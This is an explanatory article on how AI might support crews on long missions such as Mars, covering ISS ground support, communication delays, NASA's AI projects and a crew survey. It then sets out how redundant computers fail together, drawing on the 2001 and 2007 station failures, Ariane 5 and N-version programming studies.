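# AI on long space missions: shared failures, fading crew skills and faults that spread through life support

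## Why distant crews will depend on onboard computers and AI

Long space missions, especially a crewed flight to Mars, would take astronauts too far from Earth for mission control to help them in real time. On every human mission so far, people on the ground have monitored the spacecraft's equipment, diagnosed faults and told the crew how to deal with them. NASA, the US space agency, expects onboard computers to take over part of that work and is looking for artificial intelligence (AI) that could help. This work matters most for life support, which supplies oxygen and water, removes carbon dioxide and contaminants, and controls cabin pressure and temperature.

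### How the ground runs the space station

The International Space Station orbits a few hundred kilometres above the Earth, close enough for astronauts and controllers to talk without a noticeable delay. The crew does the experiments and repairs while controllers in Houston run the vehicle. Parisi, McTigue and colleagues, in *Extreme Problem Solving II*, count more than 80 experts across 22 console disciplines, each the specialty of one desk, such as power or thermal control. They work around the clock in three shifts. (NASA's presentations differ on whether 80 is the number on duty at one moment or over a whole day.) Vera (2025), in *From Space to Street*, breaks the staff down into more than 50 operators in the flight control room and its supporting rooms, more than 30 engineers in the Mission Evaluation Room, which investigates faults, and about 20 more specialists on call.

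Astronauts typically have no access to the telemetry, the stream of measurements that the station transmits to controllers on the ground, because nobody expects them to monitor it, as Buckland, Parisi and colleagues explain in *NASA's Identified Risk of Adverse Outcomes Due to Inadequate Human-Systems Integration Architecture*. Controllers carry out some procedures without crew input, and they may change settings on the station without the crew knowing while they look for the cause of a fault. When the crew has to do a job by hand, controllers often read out the steps one by one. The crew commonly stops partway and waits while engineers consult their fault trees and debate what to do next.

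A docking in June 2024 shows how much this support can matter. Wu's *When Earth Is A Pale Blue Dot* describes how the thrusters on Boeing's Starliner capsule began to fail as it approached the station with two astronauts aboard. Butch Wilmore took manual control after the first failure. After the third, breaking off the approach was no longer an option, and after the fourth, Wilmore could not fully control the vehicle. Teams in Houston, working near or beyond the limits of their flight rules, restored four of the five lost thrusters through a series of test firings, and the capsule docked.

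### What changes on the way to Mars

That rescue depended on conversation between the crew and the ground, but a radio signal takes a few minutes to reach Mars when the planets are close and up to about 22 minutes when they are far apart. ICT&health's *NASA and Google test AI-powered robot for space missions* (2026) gives 44 minutes for the round trip. Advice takes longer because the ground also needs time to work on the problem. In slides for a conference talk with the same title as their paper, Buckland, Parisi and colleagues (2022) allow 20 minutes for the crew's message to arrive, 15 for the ground to work on the problem and 20 for the answer to come back. The crew would therefore receive advice based on the ship's condition 55 minutes earlier, or 59 minutes earlier if the signal took 22 minutes each way.

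Parisi and colleagues expect flight controllers to refuse to "command in the blind", which means altering a vehicle based on stale data and without immediate feedback. At times there will be no contact at all, for example when the Sun lies between Earth and the crew.

Distant crews lose other kinds of help besides conversation with Earth. A space station crew can leave within hours. If a part fails, the crew swaps the whole unit for a spare, and the next cargo ship brings another. For Mars, Vera's slides assume a mission of about three years with no resupply in transit, and once the ship is three or four weeks out, getting home takes a year. A Mars crew with few spares would have to open a failed unit and repair the component inside. The crew would probably number four. Most of NASA's work on the problem uses that number, and a crew of four has lived in a simulated Mars habitat in Houston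 since October 2025 (NASA, 2026).

Responsibility would pass to the crew gradually as the communication delay grows. Wu's slides outline the order, using notional delays. When the round trip takes a few seconds, the crew has to pilot the vehicle, as Apollo 11's crew did when landing. With longer delays, the crew has to do complicated jobs, such as assembly work on a spacewalk, without live guidance. Once the delay reaches minutes, the crew must also make urgent decisions, such as restarting a critical system that has shut itself down. At around ten minutes, it manages the state of the whole vehicle. Ground teams keep the slow work of analysis and strategy and, in Vera's plan, everything that is not urgent.

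### The risk that the crew cannot keep the ship working

NASA's Human System Risk Board tracks about 30 risks to people in space, most of which concern what spaceflight does to the body and mind. One concerns losing the ground team's support, and the board named it the risk of adverse outcomes due to inadequate human-systems integration architecture. "Architecture" here means how crew, machines and people on Earth communicate and work together to run a mission. Buckland and colleagues also describe the risk as the possibility that "the crew will not be able to keep the vehicle alive". NASA's public page, *Risk of Inadequate Systems Operations Support*, uses a newer name for the risk and confirms that crews still rely on real-time assistance when problems arise.

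The board scores each risk for likelihood and for consequence. In the 2022 slides, the likelihood is 5 for every type of mission, from a short stay in Earth orbit to a Mars landing. The consequence score rises from 2 in Earth orbit to 3 for a lunar landing and 5 for Mars. So the board expects trouble on every type of mission, but expects it to do more harm farther from Earth, once nobody on the ground can step in.

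Buckland and colleagues divide the response to an anomaly, meaning any notable departure from expected behaviour, into four steps: detecting it, diagnosing it, deciding on an intervention, and carrying out the work in time. Ground teams do nearly all of the first three for the station. Diagnosis may be the hardest to hand over, because engineers repeatedly form a hypothesis, try something on the vehicle, and revise the hypothesis based on the result. They do this with design data and manufacturers' records that exist only on Earth. A Mars crew may have to follow the same process without ground support.

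Buckland and colleagues counted the International Space Station's anomalies that required urgent diagnosis by mission control and found 1.7 a year over its lifetime. The rate was 3 to 4 a year while the station was new. Ten of the 11 crewed Apollo missions had a significant anomaly in which the crew relied heavily on mission control's expertise in real time.

These rates allow a rough forecast for a mission of 32 months (2.67 years), near the middle of the 730 to 1,224 days that the risk board uses for a Mars landing mission.

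| Assumed rate of urgent anomalies | Working | Expected in 32 months |
|---|---|---|
| Station's lifetime average | 1.7 × 2.67 | about 4.5 |
| Early rate for one year, lifetime average afterwards | 3.5 + 1.7 × 1.67 | about 6 |
| Early rate throughout | 3 × 2.67 to 4 × 2.67 | 8 to 11 |

All three rows assume that a Mars ship would break down about as often as the station. The ship's rate could be lower, because the station is far larger and has more parts to fail. It could also be higher, because the station gets new parts and constant attention from the ground, and a Mars ship might spend much of its only voyage in the early phase, when faults are more common. If anomalies also occur independently and at a steady rate, even the lowest row leaves only about a 1 percent chance of a mission with none. Apollo's rate is not useful for this estimate. About three urgent problems per flight of roughly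 ten days would scale up to some three hundred, but that figure reflects the hazards of short, busy lunar flights in new vehicles more than those of a long cruise.

Most of the figures come from one group of researchers around NASA's Ames Research Center who study this risk, and the Apollo count of urgent problems depends partly on experts' judgement of what was urgent. A stricter reader might get a lower number, but it would have to be lower by a factor of four or more before a Mars crew could reasonably hope to avoid an urgent problem. Lesser alarms are much more frequent. Wu's slides record 660 station alarms of the class that calls for immediate action by crew or ground, about 29 a year, which would come to 77 over 32 months.

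### Rules, learned models and agents

People use "AI" for different kinds of software, which can go wrong in different ways. Automation, the broadest term, means equipment or software that performs a task without a person carrying out each step. Most automation on spacecraft follows fixed rules that engineers wrote. A learned model is software that has picked up patterns from examples. In a podcast that NASA (2026) published in May, the agency's acting chief data and AI officer, Kevin Murphy, contrasted learned models with the "expert systems" of the 1980s and 1990s, for which programmers coded every rule by hand. An AI agent is an AI model that chooses and carries out a series of actions through software tools.

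If carbon dioxide starts to rise in a cabin, a computer following a fixed rule might switch to the backup scrubber, which removes carbon dioxide from the air, once the reading passes a set limit. A learned model trained on years of scrubber data might flag the trend long before then, because it resembles the start of an earlier valve fault. An agent could then look up the maintenance procedure, command a test of the valve, read the result and decide whether to switch scrubbers. The same language model can serve as an adviser or as the core of an agent, depending on which commands engineers let it issue, and designers can keep that set small.

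An engineer can read a fixed rule and see what it will do and which situations it does not cover. Nobody wrote the patterns inside a learned model, so confidence in it has to come largely from testing. Tests of an agent must cover sequences of actions, because each action changes the state of the ship before the next one.

The standard protection against breakdown in all of these systems is redundancy, which means having more than one unit that can do the same job, so the system keeps working if one fails. The station has two external cooling loops for this reason. Conventional software for fault detection, isolation and recovery uses fixed rules to detect a fault, locate it and apply a pre-planned response, often switching to the other unit.

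### What controls life support now

On the station today, that software and the ground team share the work. In one of Vera's 2025 slides, fault detection, isolation and recovery comes first, using pre-loaded responses, and the ground team follows, using its own knowledge. In 2013, for example, a cooling pump shut down automatically and flight controllers then took over. For the Moon and Mars, the slide adds a response by the crew and lists physics-based models, rule-based AI and machine learning among the technologies that might support it.

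Murphy said in the May 2026 podcast that NASA does not really have AI making decisions for it at this time, and that a human should stay in the loop for high-consequence decisions. Neither Vera's slide nor Murphy's remark mentions life support by name, so it is an inference that fixed rules, controllers and crew run it without any learned model. NASA's recent requests to industry are consistent with that inference. The claims below about AI in charge of a Mars ship's air and water are extrapolated from other machines and other work.

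### What NASA is building and testing

AI for crews is most advanced in medicine. The Crew Medical Officer Digital Assistant is a program for diagnosing and treating illness when a crew can't reach a doctor on Earth in time. Google and NASA built it as a proof of concept and trained it on spaceflight literature. They tested it on a range of medical scenarios, scoring its answers with a framework that medical schools use to examine students' clinical skills. Google's own account, *How Google and NASA are testing AI for medical care in space* (Kelly, 2025), reports promising early results but gives no figure. Economy Middle East's *NASA, Google unveil new AI tool to support astronaut health* puts the diagnostic accuracy in early tests at 74 to 88 percent. At those rates the program would be wrong between one time in eight and one time in four, which is tolerable for a second opinion but alarming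 when the crew has no other.

The assistant began as a cloud service, which would be unavailable to a ship near Mars. NASA has since been testing an offline version with the software company Red Hat, whose tools run language and image models directly on local hardware, in this case the ground twin of a computer aboard the station. Tarre (2026) reported the tests in June in *NASA tests offline medical AI assistant for astronauts*. Once the system is validated on Earth, the developers plan to demonstrate it to NASA's leadership, which will decide on further use.

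In late October 2026 the same partners showed a robot. *NASA, Google test AI-powered medical robot for deep space missions* (Dille, 2026) describes it as a proof of concept for medical needs and routine tasks. It moves equipment, organises tools and handles supplies. According to ICT&health, if an astronaut had back pain that suggested kidney stones, the robot could fetch and prepare the ultrasound machine, while a human medical officer would read the images and choose the treatment. The robot takes spoken instructions. *Google and NASA build AI medical robot for Mars missions* (Udinmwen, 2026) gives its success rate as 85 percent, a sign that the work is at an early stage.

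Anderson (2026), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in Human-Rated Spacecraft Systems for Long Duration Spaceflight Missions*, reviews NASA's Autonomous Systems and Operations project, which tested decision-support software on the station between 2014 and 2016. The tools helped with fault detection and decisions but still required significant human oversight. CIMON, a voice-controlled companion that reached the station in 2018, ran its AI on IBM's computers on the ground, an arrangement that works in Earth orbit but not much beyond it. In December 2025, Stanford University (2025) described the first AI-based control of a robot on the station. A machine-learning system helped Astrobee, a toaster-sized free-flying cube, plan its movements 50 to 60 percent faster.

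Mission control is also trying out AI for its own work. FedScoop's *From space photography to mission readiness, NASA turns to AI* reports on an agent called Holy Grail, which searched ten kinds of data for signs of whether the Artemis II Moon mission was ready to fly. It gave a summary to officials, who made the go or no-go decision. NASA is also working with Microsoft on a prototype that would fill one position in a flight controller's back room. The controller would talk to it over a headset, just as they talk to the human specialists there.

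The project closest to life support is so far only a request for information, issued for planning and with no contract on offer. Early in 2026, NASA asked companies how they could help crews respond to anomalies without support from Earth, with replies due on 18 February. *NASA seeks industry input on AI-driven anomaly response for Earth-independent crewed missions*, in Military & Aerospace Electronics, lists the faults of interest, which include those in life support, power, thermal control and propulsion. NASA wants software that can detect an anomaly in the telemetry, infer its cause with a stated level of confidence, predict what will fail next and when, and then write and check a new procedure for the crew. The agency has been evaluating such technology with simulated data, test rigs and data from the station, including demonstrations on urine processors and carbon dioxide scrubbers.

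Almost everything on this list gives advice. The medical assistant suggests a diagnosis, Holy Grail summarises, and the anomaly software would propose a procedure that the crew could decline. The robot and Astrobee act on the physical world, but a misplaced tool or a clumsy flight path is much less dangerous than a closed oxygen valve. NASA's plans distinguish fairly clearly between advice and control, but the distinction could become less clear on a Mars ship. If a crew had 20 minutes to act and no independent way to check a procedure that software had just composed, they would in practice have to follow it.

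### Why four people are not enough

The case for AI on these missions rests on how much less experience a crew has than its ground team. A flight controller needs about two years to certify on a single system and longer to become a specialist, and then uses those skills constantly. An astronaut spends about two years in basic training and another two preparing for a particular flight, and has to cover close to 20 subjects, from life support and spacewalks to photography. In total, the ground team has about 660 years of console experience, while an average crew of four has 91 years of relevant work. Even these totals understate the crew's disadvantage. In the 2022 slides, D. Dempsey, a NASA training expert, argues that four people with 25 years each cannot replace ten people with ten years each on ten different consoles, although both groups have 100 years between them, because the work also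 requires "experience in unique console positions."

More training will not close the gap. According to Wu, crews now train for about ten months per month of mission. At that ratio, 32 months in space would require almost 27 years of preparation, but flight operations experts think a Mars crew should train for two years at most. The rocket engineer Wernher von Braun, who used Antarctic expeditions as a model, wanted at least 70 people on the journey. NASA is not planning for 70. A larger crew would help, but every extra person needs air, water, food and room.

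Machines will therefore have to do what small crews do badly, above all monitoring. Sustained monitoring tires even a full shift of specialists, and four astronauts also have to sleep, eat and maintain the ship. Software can follow every measurement at once and bring up the right page of a manual in a second. Written procedures alone will not be enough, because they run only "one failure deep", as Vera puts it, and offer little help if a second thing breaks before the crew has fixed the first.

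The researchers who make this case are also wary of it. Their 2022 slides list four assumptions that they consider mistaken if any one is treated as the whole answer: that engineers can design out anomalies, that AI will deal with them, that mission control can carry on despite the delay, and that enough training will prepare the crew. They think a Mars mission needs progress on all four. Wu cites earlier research showing that automated systems can add to people's workload and make their tasks more complex, especially when something has gone wrong and the designers gave too little thought to the people involved. Buckland and colleagues also wrote that AI will not replace human creativity, critical thinking and problem-solving. They made that judgement in 2022 without experimental evidence, and AI has changed a great deal since. Even a much more capable system would need sensors in the right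 places, a model of the actual ship and someone to make repairs.

### What crew members want from it

Between June and July 2025, Anderson sent an online survey to 123 likely users, 73 in NASA's astronaut office and 50 in its office for analog astronauts, who live through simulated missions on Earth. Twenty-seven people began the survey and 25 finished it. Seventeen of the 27 had analog experience and only eight had flown in space.

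No respondent preferred to have AI make decisions fully autonomously. Sixteen favoured collaboration between human and AI, and 14 favoured human decisions with AI as a tool (respondents could evidently choose more than one answer). Anderson then gave them four scenarios: running life support, routine checks, a failed carbon dioxide scrubber with a working backup, and a hull puncture with air escaping. In all four, respondents most often preferred AI as an assistant that executes commands under supervision. As the scenarios grew more dangerous, more respondents required the AI to be at least 99 percent free of error, with the share reaching 92 percent in one case. Nearly all wanted a human override available at all times, and most would accept only minimal risk of AI failure in life support.

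The written comments vary more than the totals. One respondent complained that current AI "will confidently tell you lies" and said a human crewmate who did so would lose their place on the flight. Another would trust a system that could not explain its decisions if it had outperformed humans in tests. A third, an engineer with experience of old shipboard machinery, wanted people to keep operating and repairing the systems so that the knowledge would not be lost.

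Anderson calculates a margin of error of about 17.6 percentage points. That formula assumes a random sample, but the respondents were volunteers who may have had stronger views on AI than their colleagues, so the true uncertainty is larger. The survey is decent evidence that this small group wants AI as a supervised assistant. It measured only preferences and tested no system, so it provides no data on whether supervision would work in an emergency two years into a mission, when a message takes 22 minutes to reach Earth.

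Handing part of the ground team's work to onboard computers exposes a crew to three risks in particular. The first is common-cause failure, in which a shared wire, design or software error disables several redundant units, so the backup fails with the unit it was meant to replace. The second is skill decay, the loss of a trained ability through lack of practice, which can leave astronauts unable to take over a job that the automation has been doing. The third is cascading failure, in which one failure causes others in equipment that depends on the failed part, as when a loss of cooling shuts down the machines that clean the air.

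## Why identical backup computers fail together

Redundancy protects a spacecraft's computers extremely well if their failures are independent, meaning that one computer's failure doesn't make the others more likely to fail. Failures aboard the International Space Station have not always been independent. In April 2001 its three American command computers all failed within about a day, and in June 2007 the computers that ran the Russian half failed together.

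### What a shared cause does to the odds

Suppose a ship carries three identical computers, any one of which can do the job alone, and each has a 0.001 chance of failing during the mission. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing all three is 0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a billion.

That calculation leaves out any event that reaches all three computers. Such common-cause failures can defeat the purpose of redundancy, as Rausand and Lundteigen note in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*. The nuclear industry led the work on estimating them, beginning with an American reactor safety study in 1975. The simplest estimate is the beta-factor model, which splits each unit's chance of failure, p, into two parts. A fraction β (beta) comes from shared causes, and the model assumes that a shared cause always disables every unit at once. The rest comes from faults that strike one unit at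 a time. For three units:

P(all three fail) ≈ βp + [(1 − β)p]³

If β is 5 percent, the shared part is 0.05 × 0.001, or 5 × 10⁻⁵. The independent part is 0.00095 cubed, about 8.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is too small to matter. The chance of losing all three is therefore about one in 20,000, or 50,000 times what it would be if all failures were independent.

| Units carried | Chance that all fail, if independent | If β is 1% | If β is 5% |
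|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2 | 1 in a million | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 19,600 |
| 3 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 4 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 20,000 |

With β at 5 percent, the second computer makes the ship almost 20 times safer, and the third and fourth add almost nothing. Cutting each computer's chance of failure to a tenth would make a total loss a thousand times less likely if failures were independent, but only ten times less likely with β at 5 percent. To bring the chance of a total loss back to around one in a billion, the designers would have to reduce β to about one in a million.

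The 5 percent is only an illustration. The true value is hard to find because most models of common-cause failure take their parameters from operating records (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022, *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*), and a new Mars ship would have none. The model is also crude, because a real cause may disable two units and leave the third working. More elaborate models use a separate fraction for each number of units that fail together.

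Shorthill and colleagues divide a common-cause failure into a shared cause and a coupling mechanism, which lets the cause reach several units. When the Russian computers failed in 2007, the cause was moisture and the coupling mechanism was a wire running to all of them.

### One short circuit in 2007

The European Space Agency (ESA) had supplied the Russian computers, which a company in Bremen developed, and they had worked without trouble since 2000. There were three central computers and three terminal computers. NASA's *The International Space Station*, a book by the agency's flight directors, explains that all three computers in a set run at the same time and compare results. If one computer's result differs, the other two continue without it. This voting protects against a wrong answer from one computer, but not against a loss of power to all three.

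On 13 June 2007, while the space shuttle Atlantis was docked at the International Space Station, there was "a complete shutdown of secondary power" to all the central and terminal computer channels, according to an internal NASA report quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *Space Station* (2007). The station's atmosphere control system stopped working. The Russian thrusters could no longer hold the station steady, so the American segment and Atlantis's thrusters took over, as Malik (2007) reported in *Engineers Close in on Source of ISS Computer Crash*.

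By July, NASA's deputy station manager thought the station's new solar arrays were probably not to blame for the failure. The timing had been misleading, because Atlantis's crew had just installed the pair when the computers failed. Russian officials had blamed "dirty" electricity from the arrays. Another theory was that the enlarged station was building up an electric charge as it moved through the Earth's magnetic field. On 16 June, ESA's *International Space Station* (2007) also suggested an event outside the computers, probably during the changes to the power supply.

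Meanwhile, the crew had got the computers working again without knowing what was wrong with them. Engineers suspected that a device that monitored the power supply was sending false commands, so the crew used jumper cables to bypass it on two of the three redundant channels. Four of the six computers restarted and stayed up overnight. Controllers then tested the repair for four hours, and the Russian computers handled a series of handovers of control. If they had failed, managers would have kept Atlantis at the station for another day of troubleshooting, according to Route Fifty's *NASA helps review space station failure* (2007). The shuttle left on 19 June.

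Finding the cause took weeks longer. Scopes and probes showed nothing. Fyodor Yurchikhin and Oleg Kotov, the two cosmonauts aboard, eventually took the boxes and cabling apart and found that the connector pins from the power-monitoring device were wet and corroded. IEEE Spectrum sets out what had happened:

1. A nearby dehumidifier was malfunctioning. It kept switching on and off, releasing surges of water vapour, and a stream of cold air from it chilled the computer cables.
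2. Water condensed on the connectors and corroded them.
3. The corrosion caused a short circuit in one of the command lines from the power-monitoring device.
4. That line carried a "power off" command to all three redundant processing units. Its purpose was to protect them by switching them off if the electricity supply became dangerous.
5. The short circuit had the same effect as a real command, and all three units shut down.

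The jumper cables had worked because they kept the "power off" line inactive. They also left the computers unprotected against a real surge, but by then the power supply had stabilised. In August the crew replaced the boxes and most of the cabling with new equipment from ESA, which had arrived on a cargo ship. They found mould and cold droplets behind the old unit. One new cable was 40 centimetres too short, so they kept the old one, which had no corrosion. They made a barrier against the cold from a spare reference book and grey tape.

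In his IEEE Spectrum article, James Oberg, a veteran of NASA's mission control, judged that the same failure on the way to Mars would probably have been fatal, though he didn't estimate how long a ship could last without its computers. The station's crew completed the repair in about three days, using only cables that were already aboard. A Mars crew would have cables too, but the station's crew also had a docked shuttle to keep the station steady, specialists working on the fault in Houston, Moscow and Bremen, and new hardware that could follow within two months.

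The Bremen team could run tests on spare computers of the same type. But ESA also had identical computers in its new cargo ship, due to fly early in 2008, and similar ones in its Columbus laboratory, so it had to find out whether those could fail in the same way. Using one design makes testing and repair easier, but it also spreads any weakness to every vehicle that uses it.

### Three command computers in 2001

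The three American computers were arranged differently, with one in control, a second ready to take over immediately, and the third on standby. Each stored its operating software on a spinning hard drive.

Late on 24 April 2001, with the shuttle Endeavour docked, the station's computer 1 lost contact with its hard drive and failed when controllers tried to reset it. Computer 2, which had identical software, took over automatically. Eight hours later it also had trouble reading its drive, so controllers switched to computer 3, which failed too. *Computer problems overcome during STS-100* (Burt, 2001) reports that mission control then lost all telemetry from the station, and the crew could not connect to any of the American computers. Endeavour's radio was the only link between the ground and the astronauts. The station's new robot arm was left holding the pallet on which it had travelled to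 orbit, and the software needed to move the arm normally was inaccessible on the failed drives.

For several hours controllers sent commands without knowing whether they had any effect. Then they sent one to turn off a light in the Destiny laboratory, and the crew saw it go out. Computer 3 was evidently still carrying out commands but returning no data. Before going to bed, the astronauts pointed a television camera at the light and routed the picture through Endeavour so that controllers could use the light as a signal overnight.

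Controllers shut down computer 3 and restarted computer 2, but it failed about 40 minutes later, during an attempt to restore the station's own radio link. For the first time, all three command computers were out of action.

A program called Mighty Mouse then restored control. It ran on two computers in another module, Unity, that had managed the American segment until Destiny arrived that February. If the program detected that no command computer was in charge, it switched each one off and on in turn to give it a chance to start up. If none did, the Unity computers would take back a small amount of control. Computer 2 restarted, but nobody on the ground knew until the astronaut Susan Helms checked with a laptop in the morning, as Harwood (2001) reported in *'Mighty Mouse' computer saves the day aboard station*. The Unity computers failed soon afterwards, and controllers had to restore them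 too.

Mighty Mouse could help because the Unity computers did not have hard drives, the part that was failing. According to NASA, only the command computers and the payload computers, which run experiments, had them. Unity's computers were still from the same family as the others, so they were only partly a dissimilar backup. Mighty Mouse could also only restart a computer, which was enough for computer 2 but would not have repaired a broken drive.

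### How far the 2001 failure had a common cause

Engineers first suspected a software bug and held back the programs for the robot arm and an antenna while they looked for it. Within days the evidence pointed to the hardware. The drives in computers 1 and 3 had stopped spinning, while computer 2 had a known, less serious problem (Harwood, 2001, *Unlikely failures triggered computer shutdowns*). When astronaut James Voss asked whether there had been any warning that two drives would fail the same way at almost the same time, a NASA manager replied that it had been "a total surprise".

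Investigators eventually attributed the two drive failures, which happened nearly together, to a design problem. Coincidence is a poor explanation. Even if the drives lasted only a year on average, the chance that either of the other two would fail within a day of the first would be only about 2 in 365, or one in 180. With better drives, it would be lower still. Aviation Week's *STATION'S WARPED DRIVES* also distinguishes the two drive failures from "a different problem" on the third computer.

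NASA's book gives a simpler version, in which damage to the disk surfaces caused all three drives to fail. It also dates the failures to "during and after" the mission, so computer 2's drive may have failed later. The engineers' account from the week of the crisis is more specific and probably more reliable for that period. According to that account, a common cause disabled two computers, and a separate weakness made the third unreliable when the station needed it. The basic beta-factor model cannot represent this case because it assumes that a shared cause disables either all the units or none.

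The crew replaced computer 1 with a similar computer used for payloads and built a new computer 3 from parts on board, while teams on the ground worked around the clock to load the software. Controllers also turned off an automatic response that would have shut down computer 2 if its drive failed. NASA then brought forward a plan to replace the drives with solid-state memory, which has no moving parts. *International Space Station Program Status* (Castle, 2001) describes installing the memory first in a payload computer and then in the backup command computer, with a check after each step. Installing it everywhere at once would have exposed all the computers to any fault in the new memory.

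### Other ways to reach every unit

An uploaded file can also be the shared cause of failure. At the first major upgrade of the command software, the operations team loaded a table listing the equipment to switch off in a power shortage. The list was still correct, but the new software stored it at a different place in memory, so the old file overwrote critical code and the primary computer failed. When the backup took over, software on the ground automatically resumed the upload, and the backup failed too. The third computer survived because nobody had yet set it up to communicate through the relay satellites. When it took over, the station lost contact with the ground, which gave the team time to stop the upload. NASA now rebuilds such files for every release, and its ground software abandons an upload if a different computer takes over.

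Manufacturing defects are another threat. In 2011 NASA learned that some new processor cards for the station might contain a part that would disrupt their internal clocks and crash the computers. Ten cards were already in orbit, and engineers estimated that one of them was bad. The astronaut Don Pettit used part of his small allowance for personal belongings to bring an oscilloscope, and the crew tested the cards before relying on them.

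Computers running identical software can also fail at the same moment. In 2006 NASA had to plan for a shuttle flight that might run past New Year, when the shuttle's main computers would advance to day 366 but its master clock would reset to day 1. Unless the crew restarted the computers, the mismatch could have disabled all of them.

The table sorts these cases by cause. The last column gives a possible equivalent for AI, which is an extrapolation because none of the cases involved AI.

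| Shared cause | Case in spaceflight | Possible equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Power | One "power off" line to three computers, 2007 | Several AI functions on one processor or power supply |
| Environment | Condensation on connectors, 2007 | Heat, moisture or radiation affecting all the AI processors |
| Hardware design or batch | Hard drives, 2001; processor cards, 2011 | The same defective chip in every AI computer |
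| Software | Shuttle computers at New Year | One model file copied to every unit |
| Data | The outdated table | One faulty sensor feeding every AI system |
| Maintenance | The upload that continued to the backup | One update installed on every unit |

### What AI systems would share

Power, environment and hardware would affect AI much as they affect any other computer, so the known defences should carry over. NASA puts critical station computers on different power channels and keeps duplicate data cables physically apart, so that one fire or piece of debris is less likely to cut both. A Mars ship with little power to spare might instead run several AI functions, such as the carbon dioxide monitor, the power planner and the repair adviser, on one processor. If that processor stopped, the crew would lose all three, even if they had thought of them as separate systems.

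AI would probably also need faster chips than those usually used for critical work on spacecraft. Most of the station's control computers used an Intel 386, a design from the 1980s, and faster chips are much more likely to lock up because of radiation, according to NASA's book. A single particle would normally upset one chip, but a solar storm could raise the risk for every processor on the ship at once, including the backups.

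An error in a shared model file is harder to defend against. Running three copies on separate computers protects well against a broken computer, but every copy contains the error, so β is close to 100 percent here. If the file had a 0.001 chance of causing a fatal mistake during the mission, the chance would still be about 0.001 with three copies. Voting would not help, because the copies would tend to agree on the wrong answer, and the crew might take their agreement as confirmation. Some AI models choose their output partly at random, so copies do not always match. Comparing their outputs might expose an occasional slip, but not a mistake that the model makes nearly every time.

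Systems that have nothing else in common can still make the same error if they share a sensor feed. If the only carbon dioxide sensor reads low, every program that relies on it will use the same wrong figure. AI agents could also pass errors to each other directly. The station's primary command computer regularly sends status data to the backup so that the backup can take over smoothly, but NASA withholds those data from the standby computer because they might carry a software error. Similarly, if an agent gave its successor a summary of a fault, the successor could inherit a wrong diagnosis. The nearest equivalent to NASA's precaution would be to give one agent only the raw measurements.

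Controllers update the station's software by loading the new version into a backup computer, switching to it during a quiet period, and typically waiting about a day before replacing the old version on the others. If something goes wrong, they switch back. A Mars crew could similarly keep an older AI model on one computer. In a quiet day, the crew would notice if the new model crashed or gave absurd readings, but they would learn little about how it would handle a rare emergency, so they would need to keep the old version much longer than a day.

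## Whether different software or different AI models fail independently

Because copies of a program share its mistakes, designers sometimes add a backup built to a different design or by a different team. Experiments since the 1980s have found that separately written programs still fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, though less often than copies do. Recent studies suggest the same is true of different AI models.

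### Two guidance units, one program

The European rocket Ariane 5 first flew on 4 June 1996. About 40 seconds after the flight sequence began, at an altitude of about 3,700 metres, it veered off course, broke up and exploded, according to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996). The rocket had two inertial reference systems, which measure movement and orientation, so that one could replace the other. According to ESA's *Ariane 501 presentation of Inquiry Board report* (1996), both systems failed after 36 seconds of normal flight. The nozzles of the two boosters swung to their extreme position, the main engine's nozzle followed, and the rocket turned so abruptly that the electrical links between the boosters and the core broke. This triggered the self-destruct system, which worked correctly.

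Both units ran the same software, part of which came from Ariane 4. According to BTW Media, a function for aligning the unit converted a 64-bit number related to horizontal motion into a 16-bit integer, which cannot hold anything above 32,767. On Ariane 5 the number exceeded that limit. The conversion raised an error, and the software shut down the processor, as its specification required. The two units failed about one data cycle apart. Ariane 5 did not need the alignment function after lift-off, but engineers had kept the Ariane 4 timing for commonality.

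Shutting down makes sense when one computer has broken and a healthy one can take over. Here no hardware had broken, and both units ran the same program and measured the same flight. A third or fourth identical unit would have shut down too. Programmers had protected comparable conversions in the same part of the code, but not this one. This Day in Aviation's *4 June 1996, 12:34:38 UTC, T + 00:00:39* reproduces passages in which the board blamed "specification and design errors" and found that nobody had adequately tested the inertial system or the complete flight control system.

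### Writing the same program 27 times

Computer scientists proposed a remedy for this kind of fault in the 1970s. In N-version programming, several teams separately write the same program from one specification. All the versions run on the same inputs, and a voting program accepts the majority's answer. If three versions each failed independently on one input in 1,000, two or more would fail together on about three inputs in a million.

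In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether programs written separately for the same task fail independently. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system. It had to read simulated radar echoes, check 15 conditions, most of them geometric, and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases. The sets differed so that the screening would not filter out faults that several programs shared. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more cases and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

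Six of the programs never failed, and the worst handled more than 99 percent of the cases correctly. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, and eight failed at once on two of those. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates from the individual failure rates that, if the programs had failed independently, the expected number of cases with two or more failures would have been about 127. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, so Knight and Leveson rejected independence. All the common faults in their preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities, so a shared classroom was not the explanation.

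Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic but does at the limited precision the program used. More than one student checked whether three points lay on a line by measuring the angle between them, but allowed for only one of the two angles a straight line can give, zero and 180 degrees. That mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program failed in every case where the second did.

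### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, a pioneer of N-version programming, and several former students disputed the result for years. They argued that the programs were classroom exercises, that the problem was too small to allow much variety, that 200 acceptance test cases were too few, and that a more rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults. They also cited their own experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles, in which six programs, each written in a different language, rarely contained identical faults.

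In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that nobody had tested the Los Angeles programs for independence. Counting identical faults is not such a test, because two different mistakes can make two programs fail on the same input. The Los Angeles study's specification, which ran to 64 pages compared with six in their own, also told the programmers which algorithms to use, leaving less room for variety. In response to the criticism about inexperience, they noted that one student with more than ten years of professional programming experience had made faults that coincided with those of a student with none.

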